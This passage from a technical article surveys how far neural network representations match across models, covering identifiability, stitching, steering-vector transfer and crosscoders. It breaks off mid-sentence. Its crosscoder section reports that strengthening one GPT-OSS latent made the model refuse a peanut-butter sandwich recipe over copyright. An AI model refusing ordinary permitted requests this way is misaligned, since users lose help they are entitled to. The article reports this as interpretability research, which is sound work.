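With ρ = 10, both networks give label 1 a probability of 0.9999. Network A gives label 2 a probability of about 0.000000002, while network B gives it about 0.00005, and for label 3 the two values are swapped. The KL divergence is about 0.0005, and it approaches zero as ρ grows. The activation vectors don't depend on ρ, so the best linear map from network A to network B still accounts for only half of the variance.

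The proof for equal outputs used logarithms, so it relied on unlikely labels as much as on likely ones. The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so unlikely labels barely affect it. But in this example, the two networks' geometry differs on the unlikely labels.

Nielsen and colleagues built a similar pair of models. When they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the similarity of the last layers by mean canonical correlation, which pairs the directions in the two layers that correlate best and averages those correlations. It is 1 when an invertible matrix relates the layers, but here it never rose above 0.001. They also proved that when each training input has only one correct label, two such models can both reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero. So a low training loss doesn't by itself make the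 representations match.

They then looked for the same effect in ResNet18 classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, with only two units in the last layer so that they could plot the activation vectors. Each class formed a cluster, and some classes, such as trucks and cars, were always neighbours. But in one run the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, yet their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

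This pair shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. It doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal outputs, because these two often gave quite different probabilities (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). Using only two dimensions also limits how many of the ten classes can be neighbours. A wider layer might not have this limit.

### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

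A measure based on log probabilities might detect important differences that KL divergence misses. Nielsen and colleagues define one that tracks how much the gap between two models' log probabilities varies across inputs and labels. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' last layers, each with d units, is at most 2dε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two units and 0.0005 for 1,000. The distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any similarity between their last layers.

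The distance can still be a useful measurement. In an artificial task with points in a plane, the researchers trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had smaller distances between their outputs on average, and their last layers were more alike. This fits the idea that larger networks converge, but the last layer again had only two units, and the task was far simpler than language or photographs.

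Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. They shift each model's logits so that they add up to zero for every input, and take the average squared distance D² between the two models' lists of logits. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ)

The logits vary along d directions, and μ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least. For networks A and B, D² is 2ρ², μ is ρ² and d is 2, so the bound is zero for every ρ. Unlike the KL divergence, it is never a reason to think these two networks must be alike. If a direction in the last layer barely affects the logits, μ is small, so under this bound even two models with very similar logits might differ in that direction.

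A small KL divergence does guarantee similar logits if no label has a probability below some number τ. But the guarantee is very weak, because it allows D² to be as large as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, and the measure used to compare their outputs can affect how closely their representations match. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence and others to minimise the squared logit distance. On an artificial dataset, all the students were 99.9% accurate, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100 photographs, with 50 units in the last layer, the correlations were 0.52 for the KL students and 0.76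 for the logit students.

They also used bird pictures that varied in 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest, and trained the teacher so that linear probes could identify them. In the KL students, probes identified the attribute barely more often than the 3% expected by chance. In students trained on absolute differences between logits, probe accuracy was within 17 percentage points of that for the teacher. So a student can learn to give the teacher's answers without keeping the directions an auditor would want to read.

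This is good evidence for training on logits if we want to copy a representation, but weaker evidence that KL divergence failed for the reason the theory gives. On the artificial data and the bird pictures, the logit students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students may simply have learned less well.

### Layers further from the output

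The last-layer theorem works because only one matrix separates the layer from the logits. The outputs of earlier layers pass through activation functions and further layers, which could turn quite different activation vectors into the same output. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for these earlier layers, but it depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances.

Let f be the part of the network up to the layer we care about, and g the part after it, so the output is g(f(x)). Suppose g multiplies the distance between any two nearby activation vectors by a number between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. If L is 0, g preserves these distances exactly.

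Two optimally trained networks compute the same output, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If g′ is invertible on its outputs, we can run the first network forwards and the second backwards. The map T = g′⁻¹∘g then turns f(x) into f′(x). Each half can change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T can change them by at most (1 + L)². A known theorem in geometry says that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and such a map is a rigid motion. The layer is therefore nearly identifiable up to rigid motions, with

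ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two activation vectors in the layer and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The limit on distortion reduces the class from all invertible matrices to rigid motions. If one network stretched the direction for red by a factor of 3, its later layers would have to shrink it back, and a small L rules that out.

The theorem relies on several other assumptions:

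- Both networks reach the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and every network that does so computes the same function.
- The later layers are smooth and discard nothing, so different activation vectors always lead to different outputs.
- The activation vectors fill a convex region, with no gaps.

The last assumption rules out separate clusters, which Nielsen and colleagues rearranged to build their counterexample. Classifiers are likely to violate this assumption. They also violate the second assumption if their later layers discard details that don't affect the class.

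The guarantee is also much too loose to give a useful numerical bound. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. The theorem therefore rules out errors as large as the whole set of activation vectors only if the later layers preserve small distances to within about 0.14%. It explains why low distortion should help, but we can't use it to calculate how closely two real networks must agree.

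For language models, Nelson and colleagues take the last hidden layer as the output of g. But if two models give equal probabilities, their last hidden layers are guaranteed to match only up to an invertible matrix, which can stretch distances by any amount. For the earlier layers to match up to a rigid motion, this matrix would have to be close to a rigid motion too.

An experiment on autoencoders for handwritten digits tested the theorem's main prediction. The middle layer had two units, and an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by a slope α controlled the decoder's distortion. At α = 1 the decoder is linear and preserves distances, while at α = 0.5 it can change them by a factor of up to 8. As the measured distortion fell, pairs of autoencoders matched more closely after a rigid motion, as predicted. But the autoencoders also reconstructed the digits less accurately,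 so close agreement between runs doesn't mean either run has learned a better representation.

### Choosing axes with independent component analysis

Even if a representation is known up to a rotation, its individual units have no definite meaning. Nelson and colleagues choose axes using independent component analysis (ICA). The first step, whitening, rescales the layer so that its activations have the same variance in every direction, which reduces an unknown invertible matrix to an unknown rotation. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes activations along different axes as independent as possible.

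In the toy example, suppose red bricks, red balls, white bricks and white balls are equally common. The two units in the original network are then independent, because red and white objects are equally likely to be round. The two units in copy 2 are not. If the first unit, (red − round)/√2, is 0.71, the object must be a red brick, so the second unit must also be 0.71. ICA would rotate copy 2 until its units were independent, which would give red and round an axis each. It couldn't determine the order of the axes or their signs, because neither affects independence.

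Nelson and colleagues prove that if a layer is nearly identifiable up to an invertible matrix, ICA's output is nearly identifiable up to a signed permutation. The proof assumes that ICA reaches a clear optimum in each network. There is no clear optimum if the activations are normally distributed in every direction, because all rotations look the same after whitening. ICA also finds at most as many axes as there are units, so it can't separate all the features in superposition.

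They measured how well different maps matched pairs of trained models. The numbers are average errors, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two activation vectors. The pairs in the middle rows are masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input:

| Models | Signed reordering | Rotation and scaling | Any matrix | ICA in each model, then signed reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
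| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA finds axes for each model without using the correspondence between the two models' activations, yet it achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best rotation did. So part of the rotation between two models can be recovered from each model alone. But even for the best pair, ICA left a larger error than the rotation did, so it doesn't reliably find the same axes in both models.

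These results provide little evidence about intermediate layers. For Pythia and ResNet-18, the researchers used the last hidden layer, which the older theorem already covers if the outputs agree and the model meets the theorem's diversity condition. They also measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which makes the fits look better than they would on new data.

If we also want the axes to match the factors that generated the data, we need assumptions about the data. Nelson and colleagues show that ICA nearly recovers the true factors if they are independent, none is normally distributed, the process that turns them into data hardly distorts distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. A white square sliding across a black picture meets the distance condition because each small movement changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

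They tested this on pictures with known factors, using a score that measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. Averaged over four datasets, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. But on the only dataset of real photographs, the score with ICA was 0.44, slightly below all three specialised methods. The researchers also used the known factors to choose the best training settings, which wouldn't be possible for a network whose factors are unknown.

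In a test on microscope images of cells, the true factors were unknown, so the test measured how well a classifier could detect whether researchers had altered a gene. The classifier was made of decision trees, which split the data along one coordinate at a time. For the gene MTOR, its AUC on new batches of images was 0.690 after whitening, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. The axes that ICA found were therefore slightly more useful than random ones.

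### The same function with a changing hidden layer

Linear networks show most clearly how much a hidden layer can vary while the outputs stay fixed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, so the output is W₂W₁x. They work out every pair of weight matrices W₁ and W₂ that achieves the lowest error on a dataset.

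Two networks can give the same outputs with different hidden layers, because W₂ can undo any invertible matrix Q that we apply to the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry information that the output doesn't need. Suppose the inputs are redness, roundness and size, and the correct output is still 3 × red + 2 × round. In one network, the first hidden unit could carry 3 × red + 2 × round + size and the second could carry size, with the output layer subtracting the second from the first. In another, the first unit could carry 3 × red + 2 × round and the second could always be zero. Both networks compute the same function, but no matrix can recover size from the second network's hidden layer.

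In one task, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant without changing the network's answers. They also moved the weights gradually from one perfect solution to another while keeping the output fixed. A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate, just as the original toy network's reader for red fails in copy 2.

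The theorem on earlier layers excludes both kinds of freedom by assumption. If the later layers hardly distort distances, they can't compensate for a Q that stretches those distances, and if they discard nothing, their output must depend on size.

### Which extra requirements fix the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights, in addition to correct outputs, forces the hidden layer to reflect the task. Requiring good performance on a second dataset or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Robustness to input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, not on which two matrices produce it.

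A network with a single hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct output is 6, so any weights with w₁w₂ = 6 are perfect. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the average squared error is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

For weights of 1 and 6, this is 37σ² + σ⁴. Its minimum is 12σ² + σ⁴, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. Noise in the input gives an error of 36σ² for any two weights whose product is 6. So minimizing the error from weight noise determines the size of the hidden unit's activation, but not its sign.

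The general result has the same form. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

| Requirement besides correct outputs | What it minimises | Hidden activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Almost arbitrary |
| Robustness to input noise | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Robustness to weight noise | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |
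| Smallest weights | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |

The last two requirements each determine the dot product between every pair of hidden vectors, and therefore the table of similarities that RSA uses. The two tables generally differ, so two networks that compute the same function can have an RSA score below 1 if each meets a different one of these requirements. Neither requirement determines which unit carries which feature.

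Many developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solutions in the last row. This may help explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues call this preference an inductive bias and not a general principle, so it is not guaranteed in networks trained in other ways.

An activation function such as ReLU rules out most choices of Q, but we can still change the representation without changing the outputs. For example, we can add units that no later layer uses, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues made changes like these to ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits. The outputs stayed exactly the same, but the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise was added to the weights, as the linear theory suggests. Duplicating units reduced accuracy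 under noise less than the other changes did, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

They also reshaped one ReLU network's hidden layer until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image, although its probabilities could change. We couldn't distinguish the altered hidden layer from the original using only those predictions.

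## How are features carried from one network to another in practice?

Identifiability theory guarantees little about the intermediate layers of real networks, so researchers usually test directly whether features in two networks correspond. They fit a mapping between the trained networks, use it to transfer an object such as an activation vector or a probe from one to the other, and check whether the transferred object still works.

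### Joining two halves with a stitch

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, the stitch. If f is the first network up to some layer and g is the second network after some layer, the combined network computes g(T(f(x))), where T is the stitch. Training adjusts only T. Researchers usually make T linear, with or without an added constant, and judge it by comparing the combined network's performance with that of the original second network. They assume that a simple T can only translate between representations, so they take a good result to mean that the first network already represents what g needs.

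In the toy case, a 45-degree rotation stitches the original network to copy 2 perfectly. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, credits Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and Bansal and colleagues (2021) with showing that linear stitches often suffice for real networks too.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two ways to train a stitch. Task loss matching adjusts T until the combined network does the task well. Direct matching adjusts T until T's output resembles the second network's own activation vectors.

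Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching between small and large language models of the same family. They trained maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. The table shows the loss on predicting the next token, where lower is better:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back |
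|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The small GPT-2 stitched to the medium one performs almost as well as the small model alone. For Pythia and Gemma, the combined model does worse than either model by itself. Mapping the vectors back restores the small model's performance almost completely (last column), so the map hasn't lost the information. The combined model does worse because the large model's late layers can't make full use of the vectors they receive.

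### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reason

Suppose every ball in the training pictures is red and every brick is white. One network learns to tell balls from bricks by colour, and another learns to do it by shape. A stitch from the colour network to the shape network can copy redness into the unit for roundness, and the combined network will sort all these pictures correctly. Direct matching would also look perfect, since redness predicts roundness exactly in them. Only a white ball or a red brick would reveal that the colour network has no information about shape.

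*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that ordinary stitching couldn't distinguish image models that relied on different cues. It also discusses a related failure that Smith and colleagues discovered, in which the stitch partly learns the task itself by using a cue that predicts the right answer but that neither network saw in training. The paper's modified method could tell the models apart and made much less use of unseen cues.

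*Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises three more objections. A stitch can use directions that have no effect on the first network's behaviour. For example, in the toy network whose next layer gives redness a weight of zero, a stitch could still pass on redness. A successful stitch can also leave out variation that normally occurs in the second network's activations, as long as the output doesn't get worse. Finally, successful stitching from the first network to the second doesn't imply success in reverse.

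An older result suggests that stitching can be too permissive about layers as well. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that late layers of an image classifier stitched well to much earlier ones, although it had predicted that each layer would stitch only to nearby layers. Early layers did not stitch well to later ones. The paper suggests that some networks may keep more detail about the image than people assume. Another possible explanation is that the late layer already encodes the class, so the stitch only has to produce a vector that leads the other network to the same class. In that case, the result is weak evidence about which layers represent the same features.

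### Carrying probes and steering vectors

A linear map between two models can also carry a single direction. The rule for carrying it depends on whether the direction is a probe, which reads a feature, or a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activation vectors to change its behaviour.

Suppose y ≈ Mx + b predicts the second model's activation vector y from the first model's x, and x ≈ Ny + c predicts x from y. Adding a steering vector δ to x changes the predicted y by Mδ, so Mδ is the steering vector for the second model. A probe w on the first model computes w·x, which is approximately (Nᵀw)·y plus a constant, so the second model's probe is Nᵀw.

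For example, in the toy network whose units carry red + round and round, M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and N has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The original network's steering vector for red, (1, 0), stays (1, 0), but its probe for red becomes (1, −1). If we used M for both, the carried probe would measure red + round. The two rules agree when M is a rotation.

The steering rule omits the constant b because a steering vector is the difference between two activation vectors, so b cancels. Chen and colleagues also omit it, but *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) adds it to the carried vector, which shifts every steering vector by the same amount regardless of concept.

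Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on three models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they planned to carry. The steering vector for a concept was the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. They compared carried steering vectors with the second model's own, setting the strengths so that both disturbed that model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

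For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the second model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and they kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. The comparison also favors the probes, because an AUC near its maximum changes little when the classes become somewhat harder to separate. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in nine cases.

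Part of the steering loss may come from the map rather than the models. The map explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the second model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough push changes what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying that they didn't know an answer. For wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, its own steering vector raised the share of "don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Vectors carried over from another model achieved 30% to 79% of the gain from the model's own vector. If Qwen was the receiving model for the lowest of these, the carried vector did no better than a random direction.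 *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts, steers towards held-out concepts, and compares the result with two controls, a random direction and a rotation fitted on mismatched concepts.

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. For truthfulness, steering with Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in averages. So "the direction for truthfulness" in Llama is ambiguous even before anyone compares Llama with another model.

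Chen and colleagues carried steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B to make the models answer in another language. The carried vectors worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map using the vectors that models use to score each possible next token, so it requires no activations. Steering vectors carried this way from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version mostly showed similar trends to the originals.

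Chen and colleagues also carried whole SAEs from smaller to larger models. The carried SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that a linear map from a narrow layer reaches only a subspace of a wider one, so a carried SAE can't reconstruct features outside that subspace. Still, for the Pythia pair, continuing training from a carried SAE took 30% to 50% less computation than training a new one to the same high accuracy. Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents for subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly.

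### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid fitting a map. Researchers choose a set of inputs called anchors and run them through both networks. They then describe any other input by how similar its activation vector is to each anchor's, usually by cosine similarity:

r(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))]

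Suppose the three anchors are a red brick, a white ball and a red ball, and the new input is a red egg, with a redness of 1 and a roundness of 0.5:

| Network | Anchor vectors | Egg | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45, 0.95) |
| Copy 2 (rotated) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0, 1.41) | (0.35, 1.06) | (0.89, 0.45, 0.95) |
| Copy 1 (swapped and rescaled) | (0, 3), (2, 0), (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (0.95, 0.32, 0.96) |

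The egg has different coordinates in the original and copy 2 but the same relative representation, because a rotation R leaves every dot product and length unchanged: (Rh)·(Ra) = h·a. Reflecting the layer, reordering its units or multiplying it all by one positive number also leaves the relative representation unchanged. Copy 1 has a different relative representation because it stretches the two units by different amounts. Adding a constant vector to every activation would also change the cosines, unless we first subtract each network's average activation.

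The method therefore assumes that the angles between representations are the same in both networks. If they are, late layers trained on one network's relative representations should work with the other's without a stitch, so researchers can use this to test the assumption. Networks A and B would fail this test because, although they have the same four features, the cosine between the vectors for z₁ and z₂ is −1 in network A and 0 in network B.

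Relative representations also discard some information. Cosines ignore length, so an egg twice as red and twice as round would get the same description. If there are fewer independent anchors than units, different directions can also produce the same list of cosines. A layer of 4,096 units would need 4,096 independent anchors to rule this out.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All the methods described so far need matched pairs of vectors from the two networks, usually their activation vectors for the same inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to translate between two models' text embeddings without such pairs. Text embeddings are single vectors that some models produce for whole passages, so that similar passages get similar vectors. The researchers used one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other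 model's embeddings of a million different passages.

Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator against a second network that tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. This alone would only make the translated embeddings look realistic as a group, and individual passages could still end up in the wrong places. Three further penalties therefore require that:

- an embedding passed through the translator and returned to its own space comes back unchanged
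- an embedding translated to the other space and back also comes back unchanged
- the dot products between passages stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating embeddings of held-out passages and checking how often the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the other space came from the same passage. Across 20 translations between five models, the passages matched 82% to 100% of the time. Six of these translations provide little evidence about the method, because the embeddings matched 99% to 100% of the time without any translation. For the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, and vec2vec's match rate was also between 82% and 100%.

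Performance fell sharply on medical records, a kind of text the translator hadn't been trained on. When it translated embeddings from the GTR model to the E5 model, accuracy dropped from 84% to 1%. The average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records resemble each other much more than general questions do, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct one but not close enough to pick out the right record. The correct record still ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, much better than the 4,096th expected by chance.

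Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Dar repeated the main experiment with a simpler method, mini-vec2vec, whose final map is linear:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters.
2. Pair up the clusters so that the table of similarities between them is as alike as possible in the two models. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times.
3. Use the paired clusters as anchors, and match each passage to the passages in the other model with the most similar relative representations.
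4. Fit a rotation to these approximate matches, translate the embeddings, match them again and refine the map.

Step 2 works only if the clusters are arranged unevenly. If the pairwise similarities among three clusters are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in both models, only one way of matching the clusters across models preserves those similarities. If all three similarities are equal, every matching fits equally well.

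Dar's method used 60,000 passages and matched 96% to 100% of them correctly in all 20 translations. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar took vec2vec's results from the original paper and didn't rerun it. For one pair of models, he had to increase the number of clusters, and some runs still reached only about 90%. These results suggest that a map close to a rotation relates these models' embeddings, at least for the kind of text he used. They don't show that the same holds for intermediate layers, since developers train embedding models specifically to make the similarities between passages meaningful.

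### Matching SAE latents between models

Matching two networks' activation vectors or embeddings does not identify which of their features correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features more directly by matching the latents of SAEs trained on different language models. They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

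They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like spaces or punctuation, pairs whose latents had no keyword in common among the five tokens that most activated each one, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

For these pairs, they tested whether the latents' decoder directions were arranged similarly in the two models, using randomly shuffled pairs as a baseline. They used two measures, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA drops the directions with little variance and then averages canonical correlations, while RSA compares the two models' tables of distances between latents. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

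Both scores are far above the baseline, so the pairing reflects a real similarity. But an RSA of 0.195 is low in absolute terms, and SVCCA can be high even if one arrangement is a stretched version of the other. The two sets of directions therefore seem to match much better after a general linear map than after a rotation.

The latents for some topics matched especially well. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83 for 24 pairs of latents about emotions, against a shuffled baseline of 0.15. For 21 pairs about countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the score was 0.39, not significantly above its baseline of 0.17.

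These results apply only to latents that Lan and colleagues had selected for responding to similar words, and the researchers note that removing the uninformative pairs raised the scores considerably. The dropped latents might represent features that only one model has, but they might also reflect differences between the SAEs, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer have many latents that don't match.

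### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching latents afterwards by training one dictionary for both models at once. The same approach works for several layers of one model. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction in each model. Leaving out constants, the version in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* computes

f = s(½(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the models' activation vectors for the same piece of text, E₁ and E₂ are encoders, and s keeps only the largest latent activations. Apart from a minor extra term, training minimises the combined reconstruction error:

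‖x₁ − D₁f‖² + ‖x₂ − D₂f‖²

A crosscoder doesn't require a linear map between the two models. When only one feature is active at a time, a crosscoder with four latents could describe both network A and network B exactly, which no linear stitch can do. For example, the latent for z₂ would have the direction (−1, 0) in network A and (0, 1) in network B.

The crosscoder's loss favours latents that both models share. Suppose there is room for one more latent, and there are two candidates. Whenever it is active, the shared candidate would reduce the error by 1 in each model, while the exclusive candidate would reduce it by 1 in the first model only. The exclusive latent would therefore have to be active more than twice as often to reduce the total error by more. In tests on artificial data, crosscoders learned exclusive features later than shared ones.

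Researchers usually look for latents exclusive to one model after training by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions, using the ratio ‖d₁‖/(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖). This is 0.5 for an evenly shared latent and 1 for one exclusive to the first model. In a crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89, so their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

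### Reserving latents for each model

The dedicated feature crosscoder, which the same paper introduced in February 2026, reserves some latents for each model. If u₁ and u₂ are the latents reserved for each model and v are the shared ones, the loss becomes

‖x₁ − D₁(u₁, v)‖² + ‖x₂ − D₂(u₂, v)‖²

The latents in u₁ can't help reconstruct the second model, so training has no reason to make them shared.

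The researchers tested this on artificial activations from 2,048 known features, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. The new version recovered more of these exclusive features than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the features, but it also usually mislabelled more latents as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference can be worse than checking a false alarm.

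Llama and Qwen had no list of true features to check against, so the researchers used steering to test whether a latent was exclusive to one model. They carried the latent's direction to the other model with a linear stitch, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. Reserved latents got the top exclusivity score more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents.

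However, the result of this test depends on the stitch. The best linear map from network A to network B turns the direction for z₂ into (−0.5, 0.5), which pushes network B equally towards z₂ and z₃. Steering would then have a different effect in the two networks, and z₂ would look exclusive to network A even though both have it.

The researchers found a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while suppressing it led to more truthful answers. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with either latent had almost no effect on the corresponding behaviour in the other model. The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B and unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening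 it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These are selected examples, and most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three training runs with different seeds, the latent for Communist Party positions appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism twice. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to find possible differences, which other tests can then check. They use "exclusive" to mean only that the other model has no corresponding direction, so Llama can still know about the Communist Party's positions.

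## How flexible can a mapping be before it shows nothing?

A stitch between two networks can succeed for the wrong reason, because it can learn to do part of the second network's computation. This risk grows as the map becomes more flexible. Researchers have studied the problem most closely for maps from a network to an algorithm, which they use to identify where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

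### Testing an algorithm by swapping hidden states

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. A map assigns values of the algorithm's variables to the network's hidden states, and changing those states must have the effect the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace part of its hidden state with the same part from a run on another input, and run the later layers on the result. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

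Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The input is four bits, and the answer is yes if both pairs (x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₄) match or neither does. The algorithm first sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂ and B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄, and otherwise sets them to 0. It then answers yes if B₁ = B₂. The network's first hidden layer has four units:

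h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ = x₂, then h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The map therefore sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the hidden state is also (1, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the network answers yes. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both are 0, the hidden state becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the network answers no. The algorithm predicts this answer because B₁ is now 1 and B₂ is still 0.

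Copying h₁ alone doesn't work. In a run on (0, 1, 1, 0), the first pair doesn't match either, so B₁ is 0 for both inputs and the algorithm predicts no change. But h₁ is 0 in that run, and copying it makes h₁ and h₂ both 0, which changes the answer to no. B₁ is therefore located in h₁ and h₂ together.

Trained networks often don't keep variables in separate groups of units. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map φ to the hidden state, swap some of the new coordinates, and map back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize the accuracy. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that had learned a version of this task. No groups of units matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed both variables. So a variable's location is a set of units if φ can't change the coordinates, and a subspace if φ can be a rotation.

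### When the map does the work

A more flexible φ can find variables that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task with two hidden units. The first, d₁, holds B₁. The second, d₂, already holds the final answer, with 1 for yes, and the output just copies it. Consider this map:

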